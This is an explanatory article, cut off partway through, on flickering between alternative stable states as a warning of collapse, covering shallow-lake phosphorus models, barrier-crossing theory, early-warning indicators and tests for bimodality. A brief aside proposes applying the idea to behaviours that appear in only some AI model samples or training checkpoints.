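# Flickering between alternative stable states as a warning of approaching collapse

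## What are alternative stable states, and what is flickering?

A shallow lake can be clear, with plants growing over its bed, or murky and choked with algae. Some lakes could be in either condition under the same weather and nutrient supply, depending on what happened to them earlier. Ecologists call these conditions alternative stable states, and call having two of them bistability. The change from clear to murky tends to be abrupt, and removing whatever caused it is often not enough to reverse it.

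Flickering is a back-and-forth between states that may come before the lasting change. The lake turns murky, clears, and turns murky again before settling in the murky state. Ecologists and climate scientists have proposed flickering as an early warning for lakes and many other systems.

### How a lake comes to have two states

In this field, the state of a system is the quantity that researchers watch. In the lake example, it is the concentration in the water of phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds algae. The driver is an outside condition that changes slowly and alters which states are possible. Here it is the rate at which phosphorus washes into the lake from the surrounding land. Eutrophication is the enrichment of a lake with nutrients.

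Deep lakes may follow the driver fairly smoothly, with a little more input giving a little more algae. Shallow lakes often don't, because of feedbacks, in which the state of the lake alters the processes that set that state. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, describes feedbacks that maintain both the clear and the murky state. In clear water, light reaches the bottom and plants grow there. The plants hold the sediment down, take up nutrients and shelter the zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae, so the water stays clear. In murky water, too little light gets through for plants to establish themselves. Waves and foraging fish stir up the bare mud, and fish eat so many of the unsheltered zooplankton that too few are left to control the algae, so the water stays murky.

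The most direct evidence that both states can exist at the same driver level comes from fish removal. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, cite whole-lake experiments in which managers sharply cut the fish population for a limited time and the lake then stayed clear, provided its nutrient level was not too high. A lasting change after a temporary intervention is hard to explain if the lake has only one stable state. However, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, dispute that the two-state account of shallow lakes helps explain long-term records of chlorophyll-a, a pigment used to measure algae.

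### The folded curve

One diagram illustrates most of the terms. The horizontal axis shows the driver, phosphorus input, and the vertical axis shows the state, the phosphorus concentration in the water. A curve marks every concentration at which the lake could come to rest for each level of input. The curve simply rises if the lake has one state, but folds back on itself like a stretched S if it has two. The lower arm of the S, the clear lake, climbs gently to the right as input grows, until it reaches a bend. The curve then turns back to the left while still climbing, bends again, and continues to the right as the upper arm, the murky lake.

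At any input between the two bends, a vertical line crosses the curve three times. The lowest crossing is the clear state and the highest is the murky one. The lake could stay at the middle crossing only if nothing disturbed it, because a small push upward would send it to the murky state and a small push downward to the clear one. The middle stretch of the curve is therefore the border between two basins of attraction, which are the ranges of starting points from which the lake returns to each stable state.

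Each bend is a fold, the value of the driver at which one stable state disappears. If input rises past the right-hand fold, the clear state no longer exists, and the lake moves to the upper arm. This is a critical transition, a lasting jump to another stable state after the system has lost or escaped the old one. If the managers then bring input back to just below that fold, the lake stays on the upper arm, which still exists there. To return the lake to the clear state, they have to lower input past the left-hand fold. A system shows hysteresis when its forward and return shifts happen at different driver values. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, for example, beds of charophytes (large algae that grow like underwater plants) collapsed in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose, and they recovered only at substantially lower phosphorus levels.

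For one fixed value of the driver, the same information can be drawn as a landscape called the potential. The system is like a ball on a hilly track, and the ball's horizontal position is the phosphorus concentration. The stable states are valleys, and the barrier between them is a ridge. The ball always rolls downhill as if through thick syrup, so it never has enough momentum to coast up the other side. As the driver rises, the ridge moves closer to the clear valley and the valley becomes shallower. At the fold, the ridge and valley merge, and the ball rolls away to the murky side.

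Storms, heat waves and winters that kill the fish constantly disturb real lakes, shaking the ball. Modellers call these irregular disturbances noise, and noise can push the ball over the ridge even while its original valley still exists.

### A model with numbers

A small model makes this exact. It goes back to Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*. In the form that students of flickering use, it reads:

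dP = (a − sP + rP⁸/(P⁸ + 1)) dt + σP dW

P is the phosphorus concentration and dP is its change over a short time dt. The term a is the input from the land, which is the driver. The term sP is the phosphorus lost by sinking into the sediment or flushing out of the lake, and this loss increases with P. The third term is recycling, the phosphorus that the sediment releases when the deep water runs low on oxygen. The eighth power makes this term behave almost like a switch. It is 0.4% of its maximum r at P = 0.5, half at P = 1, and 96% at P = 1.5. Recycling supplies the feedback, since phosphorus in the water brings more phosphorus into the water. The units are scaled to put the halfway point of recycling at P = 1, so a value such as a = 0.5 is not in milligrams.

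The last term is the noise, where dW is a random increment, equally likely to be positive or negative, and σ sets the strength. Because the model multiplies the noise by P, a phosphorus-rich lake fluctuates more than a poor one, and the concentration cannot fall below zero. *Spatial correlation as leading indicator of catastrophic shifts* (Dakos, van Nes and colleagues, 2009) uses the same lake equation with the same eighth power but with noise of constant size, so the form of the noise is a modelling choice rather than an established fact about lakes.

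With s = r = 1 and no noise, the lake is at equilibrium when input plus recycling equals loss, and both states exist for a between about 0.39 and 0.66.

| Input a | Clear state (P) | Ridge (P) | Murky state (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | none | none |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.63 |
| 0.70 | none | none | 1.68 |

As the phosphorus input a rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the clear lake's phosphorus concentration rises only from 0.50 to 0.71, which a monitoring programme might not find alarming. Meanwhile, the distance from the valley to the ridge shrinks from 0.50 to 0.11. Just past a = 0.66, the concentration climbs from about 0.77 to about 1.64. Returning the input to 0.65 then lowers the concentration by only about 0.01, and the lake clears only when a falls below 0.39.

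*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* gives the general condition: two stable states are possible only if, at its steepest, recycling increases faster with P than the loss does. With s = 1 and the eighth power, that requires r above roughly 0.49. A lake with weaker recycling gets greener smoothly, though perhaps steeply, and has no second state to flicker into.

### Slowing down and flickering

Critical slowing down means that a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a fold. In the landscape, the sides of the valley flatten, so a displaced ball takes longer to roll back. In the lake model's clear state, a small excess of phosphorus decays at a rate of about 0.93 per unit of time at a = 0.50, about 0.35 at a = 0.65, and zero at the fold. Slower recovery shows up in ordinary monitoring data because each measurement is more like the one before it. This similarity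 is usually measured by the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is near 0 for unrelated values and near 1 for values that barely change between measurements. If the model lake were measured once per unit of time under weak noise, the autocorrelation would rise from about 0.39 at a = 0.50 to about 0.71 at a = 0.65. All this assumes that the noise is too weak to push the lake out of its valley before it reaches the fold.

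Stronger noise can switch the lake to the other state before it reaches the fold. Flickering is repeated switching between two basins of attraction before the system settles in one. For example, a bad summer pushes the lake over the ridge into the murky basin, where it may stay for a while until another disturbance pushes it back. The time it spends in one state before switching is the dwell time. *Noise-induced Regime Shifts* (2012) links such occasional switches to a bimodal distribution, in which a histogram of the measurements has two peaks, one around each stable state. Researchers can also estimate the valleys of the potential from how often each value occurs, a technique called potential analysis.

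Flickering warns of collapse only if the driver is also changing. If phosphorus input keeps rising, the clear-water state will eventually disappear, and the lake will switch to murky water and not switch back. A lake whose input stays fixed in the middle of the bistable range could in principle flicker indefinitely without collapsing.

Of the several patterns that resemble flickering, the closest is a single jump caused by noise. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, class it as noise-induced tipping, in which the old state remains stable but one large fluctuation carries the system out of it. In both cases noise pushes the system over the ridge, but a single jump has no earlier excursions in the record to warn of it. Flickering requires a ridge that noise can push the system across in both directions during the period of observation.

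Some lakes, such as Alderfen Broad in England and Lake Botshol in the Netherlands, have alternated between plants and murky water with a period of about seven years. In a model that van Nes and others published in 2007, the lake's nutrient content changes slowly instead of staying fixed, which can turn two alternative states into a cycle. While plants dominate, phosphorus and dead matter build up on the bed, until decay uses up the oxygen there, the sediment releases its phosphorus, and algae take over. The phosphorus store runs down during the murky years, and the plants return. Such a lake would keep switching at fairly regular intervals even without random disturbances, whereas a flickering lake stays in each state for irregular lengths of time.

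Chaotic intermittency is harder to tell apart from flickering by eye. A chaotic system moves irregularly because of its own rules, without outside disturbance, and an intermittent one alternates between chaotic stretches and calmer or more regular ones. In *System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics*, Lee (2020) uses flickering only for rapid switching between two states in noisy systems and treats switching that involves chaos separately. His examples come from engineering. In some gas-turbine combustors, bursts of regular pulsation interrupt the chaotic noise of the flame and last longer and longer until the pulsation becomes permanent. Intermittency can therefore be a precursor too, but it has a different cause and requires different detection methods.

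### Where the idea came from

The term "flickering" comes from polar research. In *The 'flickering switch' of late Pleistocene climate change*, Taylor, Lamorey and colleagues (1993) measured the electrical conductivity of a new ice core from Greenland. They used conductivity as a proxy, a measurable trace of past conditions, for the amount of dust in the air. The conductivity swung back and forth on timescales from under five years to twenty years, and they described the pattern as flickering between two preferred states. They were struck by the speed of the swings, which seemed to require extremely rapid reorganisation of atmospheric circulation.

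Sixteen years later, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues put flickering on a list of warning signals that also included slower recovery, rising autocorrelation, rising variance and increasingly lopsided fluctuations. They argued that systems near a fold share generic properties whatever they are made of, so the same signals could work for lakes, climates and brains. The evidence for flickering was uneven. It had appeared in lake models, a study of the cold period before the present warm one had suggested it, and the small symptomless seizures in the hours before an epileptic attack resembled it. Field evidence from a lake came later, from Lake Erhai in China. Scheffer and his colleagues also warned that disturbances will often trigger a transition well before the fold, so even a good signal gives little indication of when the transition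 will happen. Flickering still appears on such lists, including the one that Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes drew up in 2026.

Some behaviours of large AI models appear in certain samples, training seeds or checkpoints and not in others, which raises the question of whether such a behaviour is becoming stable, as a flickering lake may be on its way to staying murky. A sample is one output drawn at random from a fixed model, a seed is the random starting choice that distinguishes otherwise identical training runs, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The state would be the rate at which the model shows the behaviour, in place of phosphorus.

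## Why does a system start to flicker, and how does that change its statistics?

A system can start to flicker because the driver lowers the ridge between its two valleys or because the noise gets stronger. Much of the odd behaviour of flickering records follows from how long noise takes to carry a system over the ridge, which physicists and chemists worked out well before ecologists needed it.

The lake model is awkward for this purpose because its noise grows with the phosphorus concentration. A simpler model has noise of constant strength:

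dx = (x − x³ + h) dt + σ dW

Here x is the state, h is the driver and σ sets the size of the noise. The potential is V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx. At h = 0 it has valleys at x = −1 and x = 1, separated by a ridge at x = 0 that stands 0.25 above both. The left valley represents the old state and the right one the new. Raising h tilts the landscape to the right, making the left valley shallower and the right one deeper. *A sample-paths approach to noise-induced synchronization* gives the range of h over which the model has two valleys as −2/(3√3) to 2/(3√3), or about −0.385 to 0.385. The upper limit is the fold at which the old state disappears.

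### Getting over the ridge

Suppose the system sits at the bottom of the old valley. To move it uphill, the noise has to cancel the downhill drift and also supply the upward movement. If the slope at some point is V′ and the state climbs at speed v, the noise must provide a push of v + V′. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews the theory that uses this push to estimate how likely each path is. Half the square of the push, integrated over the time the climb takes, is called the path's action. The probability that the noise produces the path is roughly exp(−action/σ²).

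A slow climb is unlikely because the noise has to hold the state against the slope for a long time, and a fast one is unlikely because it takes violent pushes. The probability of a climb at speed v against slope V′ is about exp(−S/σ²), where S is half the integral of (v + V′)² over the duration of the climb. This square can be written as (v + V′)² = (v − V′)² + 4vV′. The last term contributes 2ΔV to S at any speed, where ΔV is the height climbed, so S is smallest when v = V′ and the state climbs exactly as fast as it would have rolled down. The most likely climb therefore has S = 2ΔV and a probability of about exp(−2ΔV/σ²), or exp(−ΔV/ε) with ε = σ²/2 as the noise strength.

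The crossing is quick even when the wait for it is very long. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) report in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* that the wait for an excursion of size L grows like exp(L²/σ²), but the duration of the excursion grows only like log(L/σ). This is why a flicker in a record looks like a sudden jump after a long quiet stretch, with no gradual approach to the ridge.

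The step from probability to waiting time is short. Cut the record into stretches long enough for the system to forget where in the valley it was. Each stretch is then a fresh attempt at the ridge with the same small chance p of success, and the average number of attempts needed is 1/p. Since p shrinks exponentially as the ridge gets higher, the mean wait grows exponentially. Kramers' formula, named after the physicist Hendrik Kramers, supplies the constant in front:

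T ≈ 2π / √(V″(valley) × |V″(ridge)|) × exp(ΔV/ε)

V″ is the curvature, which is large for a sharp valley or ridge and small for a blunt one. Blunter shapes lengthen the wait, but the exponential affects it far more. The chemists van 't Hoff and Arrhenius already had the exponential part for reaction rates. According to Berglund, mathematicians did not fully prove the formula for systems with any number of dimensions until 2004.

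T is the mean time the system takes to reach the other valley. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) instead derives the exponential law from the shorter time a particle takes to reach the ridge top. *Gene regulatory networks* points out that the system falls back from the top half the time, so a completed switch takes twice as long on average as reaching the ridge top. An observer who counts every arrival at the ridge top as a flicker will therefore count about twice as many flickers as occur.

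The formula has conditions, and flickering systems tend to strain them:

- The ridge must be high compared with the noise strength. Berglund gives the relative error as of the order of √ε, so it disappears only as the noise becomes weak.
- Valley and ridge must both be rounded. At the fold they merge and both curvatures go to zero, so the formula returns an infinite wait at the very point where the system leaves at once.
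- The driver must change slowly compared with the waits.
- The noise must have the same strength everywhere and no memory from one moment to the next. The lake model breaks this condition and needs a generalised version that lets the noise strength vary with the state.

Some researchers use the waiting time as a measure of resilience, meaning how firmly a system stays where it is. *Reconstructing community dynamics from limited observations* does this for gut bacteria and warns that the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the drift, in the noise and in the position of the ridge. Small errors have large effects because the formula for the waiting time contains an exponential. In the model above with h = 0 and σ = 0.35, an analyst who overestimated σ by 10% would get about half the correct waiting time.

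### Dwell times as the valleys change

With σ = 0.35, the noise strength ε is 0.06125. At h = 0 the ridge is about 4.1 times as high as ε, and Kramers' formula gives a mean dwell time of 263 time units in either state. A system in either valley recovers from a small disturbance in about half a time unit, so 263 is long by comparison. The dwell time depends strongly on σ and would be about 13,200 at σ = 0.25 and 33 at σ = 0.5.

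The table lists the dwell times from the formula as the driver h rises, and what they imply if h stays at each value for a very long time.

| Driver h | Mean dwell, old state | Mean dwell, new state | Share of time in new state | Round trips per 10,000 time units | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 10,600 | 22 | 0.2% | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| −0.1 | 1,440 | 65 | 4% | 6.6 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 263 | 263 | 50% | 19 | 0.92 |
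| 0.1 | 65 | 1,440 | 96% | 6.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 10,600 | 99.8% | 0.9 | 0.04 |

The dwell times are approximate, and least accurate where the ridge is low. At h = 0.2, the ridge stands only 1.3 times the noise strength above the old valley. The formula gives a dwell time of 22 for the old state there, while Berglund's exact expression, a double integral, gives about 27. For the new state, the formula gives 10,600 and the exact figure is about 11,700. Across the table, the formula underestimates dwell times by 10 to 20%, which is too little to change the pattern.

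Visits to the new state are rare and brief at first. They become longer and more frequent until the valleys are equally deep, when round trips are most common. After that, the system leaves the old state quickly but hardly ever leaves the new one, so returns become rare. By h = 0.2, a return to the old state lasts about 22 time units and happens about once every 10,000 time units. The system has effectively settled in the new state, although the old one exists until h reaches 0.385.

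Lee repeats the common description that flickering becomes more frequent as a system approaches the bifurcation (here, the fold). In this model, that holds only for the first half of the approach. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes write of the barrier between the two states eroding, but only the barrier to leaving the old state falls, from 0.48 at h = −0.2 to 0.08 at h = 0.2. The barrier to leaving the new state rises by the same amount. A falling count of flickers can therefore mean either that the system is settling into the new state or that the driver has turned back and the danger has decreased. The rows for h = −0.1 and h = 0.1 have the same number of round trips and the same variance, and differ only in where the system spends its time. To interpret a drop in flickering, one needs to check which state the system was in when the flickers stopped.

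Flickering can also end without any tilt in the landscape. *A sample-paths approach to noise-induced synchronization* analyses a landscape whose two valleys stay equally or almost equally deep while the ridge between them periodically sinks and rises. While the ridge is low, the system may jump back and forth many times. When the ridge rises, the system is likely to stay in whichever valley it occupies, which is a matter of chance if the valleys are equally deep. No fold is involved, and there is no particular reason for the system to end up in the new state.

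The number of flickers in a record also varies by chance. When the noise is weak, dwell times follow an exponential distribution, a result of the mathematician Martin Day that Berglund reports. So about one stay in ten is shorter than a tenth of the mean, and about one in twenty is longer than three times the mean. At h = 0, where flickering is most frequent, a record of 1,000 time units contains about two round trips on average, and many records contain one or none.

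Even with the same valleys and noise, whether a system flickers can depend on how fast the driver changes. If h drifted from −0.2 to 0.2 over 10,000 time units, the rates in the table would give about eight round trips on the way. If the same drift took 1,000 time units, they would give fewer than one, and the record would usually show a single jump.

### Variance, skewness and autocorrelation

Switching between the two states explains the last column of the table. If a system spends a share p of its time in the new state, and the valleys lie a distance d apart, then switching adds d²p(1 − p) to the variance within each valley. At h = 0 the distance is 2 and p is one half, so switching contributes about 1, compared with about 0.03 from fluctuations within a valley. The exact total is slightly lower, 0.92, because the valleys are not quite symmetrical. The contribution is largest when the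 system spends equal time in each state and shrinks as the split becomes less even. Variance therefore rises about 25-fold as h goes from −0.2 to 0, then drops by the same factor well before the fold.

Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, peaks much earlier, because a few measurements far to one side make a distribution very lopsided. With valleys 2 apart and jitter of the size given above, it peaks when the system spends only 1 or 2% of its time in the new state. It falls to zero when that share reaches one half, because two equal peaks make the distribution symmetrical, and then turns negative.

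Autocorrelation also rises early and steeply. Fluctuations within a valley die out quickly, so at h = −0.2, with one measurement per time unit, a system that never left the old state would have a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.08. The system's position in one valley or the other stays correlated for much longer. *Timescales for stochastic barrier crossing* (2025) found that the approach to equilibrium between two valleys depends on the sum of the forward and backward switching rates, even when the landscape is tilted. At h = 0 that sum is 0.0076 per time unit, so the correlation lasts on the order of 130 time units. Together, the two effects give a lag-1 autocorrelation of roughly 0.3 at h = −0.2, 0.85 at h = −0.1 and 0.97 at h = 0. Most of the increase happens while the system still spends less than 5% of its time in the new state.

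All of these are long-run figures. Real records are short, so the number of visits in a particular stretch is mostly due to chance.

### Simulated lakes

In 2013, Vasilis Dakos, Egbert van Nes and Marten Scheffer tested how flickering affects the usual warning indicators by running the lake model in three situations.

In the first simulation, the noise was weak (σ = 0.05) and the phosphorus input rose steadily from 0.25 to 0.75 over 2,000 time steps. The lake stayed close to its clear state and jumped only when it was very near the fold, so this was a case of critical slowing down. The second simulation had the same rise in input but strong noise (σ = 0.25). It produced driver-mediated flickering, in which the rising input shrinks the clear basin until the noise can push the lake out of it. The third simulation produced noise-mediated flickering. It held the input at 0.525, halfway through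 the range with two stable states, and raised σ from 0.05 to 0.5, so the noise grew while the lake's stability landscape stayed the same.

Noise that grows with phosphorus helps the lake flicker because it makes a jump from the murky state back to the clear one more likely than constant noise would.

The three ecologists ran each situation 200 times and calculated the indicators in sliding windows of 200 points, each a tenth of the series. They measured variance by its square root, the standard deviation.

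| Indicator | Slowing down (weak noise, rising input) | Driver-mediated flickering (strong noise, rising input) | Noise-mediated flickering (rising noise, fixed input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Rises smoothly up to the shift | Rises before flickering starts, climbs steeply during it, falls once the clear state is gone | Rises throughout |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Dips at the start, then rises up to the shift | Flat until flickering starts, then jumps, then plummets | Nearly flat, then rises once σ reaches about 0.16, then falls |
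| Skewness | Peaks at the shift | Flat until flickering starts, then jumps, then returns to about zero | Rises, then stays high |

In the driver-mediated runs, flickering began around step 800, when the input was about 0.45. The clear state does not disappear until the fold, when the input reaches about 0.66, near step 1,640. The lake therefore moved between its two states for about 840 steps before the fold, and its shift to the murky state no longer coincided with the fold. Once the clear state was gone, the lake fluctuated only around the murky one, and every indicator fell back.

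The order of events matches the two-valley arithmetic. Skewness peaked and declined while the variance was still rising, as it should if the first rare visits make the distribution lopsided and later ones fill in the second peak. The late fall in autocorrelation under growing noise also makes sense. When the shaking is hard enough, the lake changes basins so often that one measurement tells little about the next. (Measuring too seldom can have a similar effect, and this becomes important for sediment records from real lakes.)

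The table summarizes 200 simulations, but a real lake provides only one time series. In single series, Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer found the windowed indicators hard to interpret. Autocorrelation and skewness were uninformative until the flickering began, then jumped irregularly to high values. Only the standard deviation had started to rise beforehand. Window size is one reason. If a lake spends 1.5% of its time in the murky state, a window of 200 points should contain three murky measurements on average, but murky points come in clumps, so a typical window has none and a few have a dozen. Skewness and autocorrelation are very sensitive to these clumps. The early rise in variance instead comes from fluctuations within the clear valley, which widen as the valley flattens and, in this model, as the phosphorus concentration rises, so every window contains evidence of it.

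Even the variance is a poor guide to how much time is left. In an earlier study, *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) simulated a pasture that collapses from high to low plant biomass at a grazing rate of about 2.60. They raised the grazing rate over 10,000 steps under strong noise and calculated the statistics in windows of 5,000 points. Autocorrelation and skewness increased, but the standard deviation rose only until about step 8,000. It then declined, even though the plants did not lose their high-biomass state for good until the fold at about step 9,560. This decline is what would be expected from the table of dwell times.

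### The same trends from other causes

Slowing down and flickering have different causes, but both raise variance and autocorrelation. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard result for a system that stays in one valley: the variance is σ²/(2α), where α is the rate at which the system recovers from a small disturbance. Slower recovery increases the variance, and it also increases the autocorrelation. Flickering increases the variance because the valleys are some distance apart, and the autocorrelation because the system stays in each valley for long periods. A rise in both indicators could therefore come from a lake that is losing its clear state but has never left it, or from one that has already been murky several times. Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer concluded that the indicators are broad signals that something important may be coming,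 and that it is hard to distinguish the two mechanisms using them. Flickering also reveals the second state, because the system visits it, and they found that estimating the valleys from the distribution of values was more informative than any trend.

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues had already sorted the methods in a similar way. They listed autocorrelation as a sign of rising memory, standard deviation and skewness as signs of both rising variability and flickering, and only a few methods, including potential analysis, as specific to flickering. They added that these few methods are not strictly early warnings, because they work only after the system has changed state repeatedly.

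Variance also rises if the noise gets stronger. A larger σ raises σ²/(2α) just as a smaller α does, but it leaves the autocorrelation unchanged, since that depends on α alone. Guttal and colleagues applied this difference to stock markets. Before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, the variance of the Dow Jones index rose strongly while its autocorrelation showed little or no trend, and four other American and European indices behaved similarly before the crashes examined. Guttal and colleagues inferred that growing shocks had pushed the markets over a ridge that was still there. The first phase of the noise-mediated lake runs shows the same pattern, with a rising standard deviation and flat autocorrelation. The inference about markets depends on the assumption that they have two valleys. Rising variance was also an unreliable signal. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, they counted sixteen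 episodes of strongly rising variance and low-frequency fluctuation, seven of which had no economic crisis near them. When they simulated noise that was strong and constant throughout, the system switched states with no consistent trend in any indicator.

In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) tested how well rolling variance distinguishes flickering from a temporary rise in noise. They simulated six model systems in two versions, with 300 runs of each version per system. In one version, the driver moved towards a tipping point and the system flickered. In the other, the driver stayed constant while the noise grew and shrank again during the middle third of the record, so the variance rose without any switch between states. For most of the systems, rolling variance ranked a flickering record above a merely noisy one about half the time, no better than chance.

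They then trained a neural network on 4,000 artificial series, half of them flickering, and it separated the two versions much better in all six systems. The noisy records never left their valley, so the network presumably relied on the jumps or the long stays between them, though the study does not establish which. On real data, it detected flickering in the body temperatures of two edible dormice about to enter hibernation but missed it in two other dormouse records. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues suspect the spacing of the temperature spikes in the missed records was unlike anything in the training set.

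The shape of the rise in variance can also help distinguish an approaching fold from growing noise. Near a fold, the recovery rate falls as the square root of the remaining distance, so the variance should grow as one over that square root, ever more steeply. Steadily growing noise can also produce a near-perfect upward trend in variance, but there is no reason to expect it to follow this curve. To avoid such false alarms, the method in Masuda (2026), *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, raises an alarm only if the accelerating curve fits clearly better than a straight line at three successive driver values. It raised an alarm before the fold in all 100 runs of a two-valley model, although early alarms tended to place the fold well short of its true position.

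The curve applies only if the system is still in its original valley when it reaches the fold. In Masuda's test model the ridge starts out 128 times as high as the noise strength, compared with about 4 times at h = 0 in the example above, so his system had almost no chance of flickering until the fold was very close. In a flickering system the variance rises to a peak and then falls, instead of rising faster and faster towards the fold. Masuda also cautions that noise can trigger the transition early.

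Variance and autocorrelation can rise before a large excursion even in a system with only one stable state. Boettiger and Hastings simulated 20,000 series from a model of such a system and kept only those that strayed more than 3.5 standard deviations from the centre. Both indicators tended to rise in the measurements just before the excursion. A path that travels far from its stable state in a short time has to take many steps in the same direction, which raises the autocorrelation, and it ends up unusually far out, which raises the variance. They found the same in a population model with two stable states, whether or not the excursion ended in the other one. A rise in both indicators before a single jump is therefore weak evidence about the system's stability landscape. Researchers who choose records because they contain a dramatic jump will tend to find warnings in them.

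## How can a record show two states and not one?

A flickering lake moves between two states, so its measurements should cluster around two levels. Some methods of detecting these clusters use only how often each value occurs, while others also use the order of the values. Any of these methods can find two clusters in a system with one stable state, or miss them in a system with two.

### Counting peaks

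The simplest method is a histogram, but its shape depends on how wide the bins are and where they start. Kernel density estimation avoids bins by placing a small bell curve over every measurement and adding the curves up. The analyst still has to choose the width of the curves, called the bandwidth. A bandwidth that is too narrow turns chance clumps into peaks, and one that is too wide merges real peaks.

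Even a perfect record of a system with two states can have a distribution with only one peak. Suppose a lake spends half its time in each state, and the measurements in each state follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same standard deviation (SD). *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) proves a rule that dates back to 1904, that the combined distribution has two peaks only if the means are more than two SDs apart. A normal curve bends downwards, like a dome, within one SD of its mean, and upwards, like a bowl, further out. If the midpoint between the two means is more than one SD from each, both curves bend upwards there, so their sum does too, and the midpoint is the bottom of a dip. If it is less than one SD from each, both curves bend downwards, and the midpoint is the top of a single peak.

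Just past the threshold the dip is barely visible.

| Distance between the means | Depth of the dip below the peaks |
|---|---|
| 2.0 SD | none |
| 2.2 SD | 3% |
| 2.5 SD | 13% |
| 3.0 SD | 36% |
| 4.0 SD | 73% |

A second peak is harder to see when the measurements split unevenly between the two states. Schilling and colleagues calculate that the means must be about 2.7 SDs apart if one state accounts for 30% of the measurements, and the same mathematics gives about 3.6 SDs for a share of 5%. A lake that has only begun to flicker has spent little time in its second state, so its record will show two peaks only if the states are very distinct.

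The combined distribution of men's and women's heights has one peak, although it is the usual textbook example of a distribution with two. In an American survey, the average man in his twenties was 69.3 inches tall and the average woman 64.1, a difference too small to produce two peaks when the SDs are a little under 3 inches. Photographs of students lined up by height do show two peaks, partly because many men a little under six feet seem to have lined up at six feet. Chance also matters, as in a 1914 photograph that shows two peaks among 175 students who were all men.

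Smoothing instead raises the threshold, because the small curves widen each cluster. A common rule sets the bandwidth to 1.06 times the standard deviation of the whole record, divided by the fifth root of the number of measurements. With this rule and an equal split, the smoothed curve should show two peaks only if the cluster means are more than about 2.2 within-cluster SDs apart for 400 measurements, or about 2.6 for 40.

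Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, devised a test that needs no bandwidth. It uses the cumulative distribution, the share of measurements below each value. The test finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve is closest to that of the data. The largest gap between the two curves is the dip, which the test compares with the dips in random samples from a uniform distribution. False alarms are rare because a uniform distribution is the borderline case of a single peak.

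Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, ran the dip test on artificial data from one or two populations. Their samples had 250 to 2,000 values and covered 1,760 combinations of distance between the populations, share of each population, skewness and sample size. The test never found two peaks in data from one population, and it detected about six in ten of the two-population samples. That figure understates its sensitivity, because Freeman and Dale counted every two-population sample as bimodal, even when the populations were only one SD apart and formed a single peak. In samples without added skew, the test needed a distance of about 3 SDs when the populations were equal in size and about 7 SDs when the smaller one made up 5% of the sample. Larger samples help only up to a point. In a simulation in *Analyzing the fine structure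 of distributions*, with 31,000 values from two equal normal curves, the dip test became reliably significant only when the curves were around 2.4 SDs apart.

The bimodality coefficient is quicker to calculate, since it combines only the skewness, the weight of the tails and the sample size. It is a poor choice for detecting flickering because skewness can raise it even when there is only one peak. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) constructed a skewed distribution with one obvious peak that scored higher than a similar one with two. A lake's first rare murky spells skew its distribution, but so do many things unrelated to a second state.

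Analysts use mixture models to answer a slightly different question, which is how many populations the data came from. They fit one normal curve, then a weighted sum of two, and compare the fits with the Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. A lower AIC is better. One curve has two parameters and the sum of two has five, so the sum has the lower AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 3.

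Comparing the fits of one and two normal curves can detect two populations too close together to form separate peaks, but it is unreliable if the populations don't follow normal curves. In Freeman and Dale's simulations, it chose two curves for 81% of the samples from a single population. They had distorted the normal shape in four-fifths of the settings by raising each value to a power, which suggests that nearly all of the errors came from the distorted samples. A second normal curve can fit a long tail with few extra parameters. The same error can occur in the lake model, because noise that grows with phosphorus produces a long upper tail even in a lake with one state. Taking logarithms of the data before fitting the curves reduces the problem.

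### Estimating the landscape

For potential analysis, Livina, Kwasniok and Lenton (2010), in *Potential analysis reveals changing number of climate states*, assume that the state x moves in a potential V under noise of constant strength σ. If conditions stay fixed for long enough, the system crosses any given value upwards as often as downwards. The downhill drift, which is proportional to V′p, then exactly balances the tendency of noise to spread the state from common values to rare ones, which is −(σ²/2)p′, where p is the probability density of x. Dividing by p and integrating gives

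V = −(σ²/2) ln p + constant

The more often a value occurs, the lower it lies in the landscape. The noise strength changes only the landscape's vertical scale, so an analyst can count the valleys without knowing how strong the noise is.

Livina and colleagues take a window of the record, estimate p with a kernel density, and fit polynomials of order two, four, six and so on to −ln p, giving more weight to common values. They stop when the ends of the fitted curve turn downwards, since such a landscape could not hold the system, and keep the previous curve. They count its inflection points, where it changes between bending upwards and bending downwards. Each pair of inflection points adds a state. They repeat this for every position of the window and for many window lengths.

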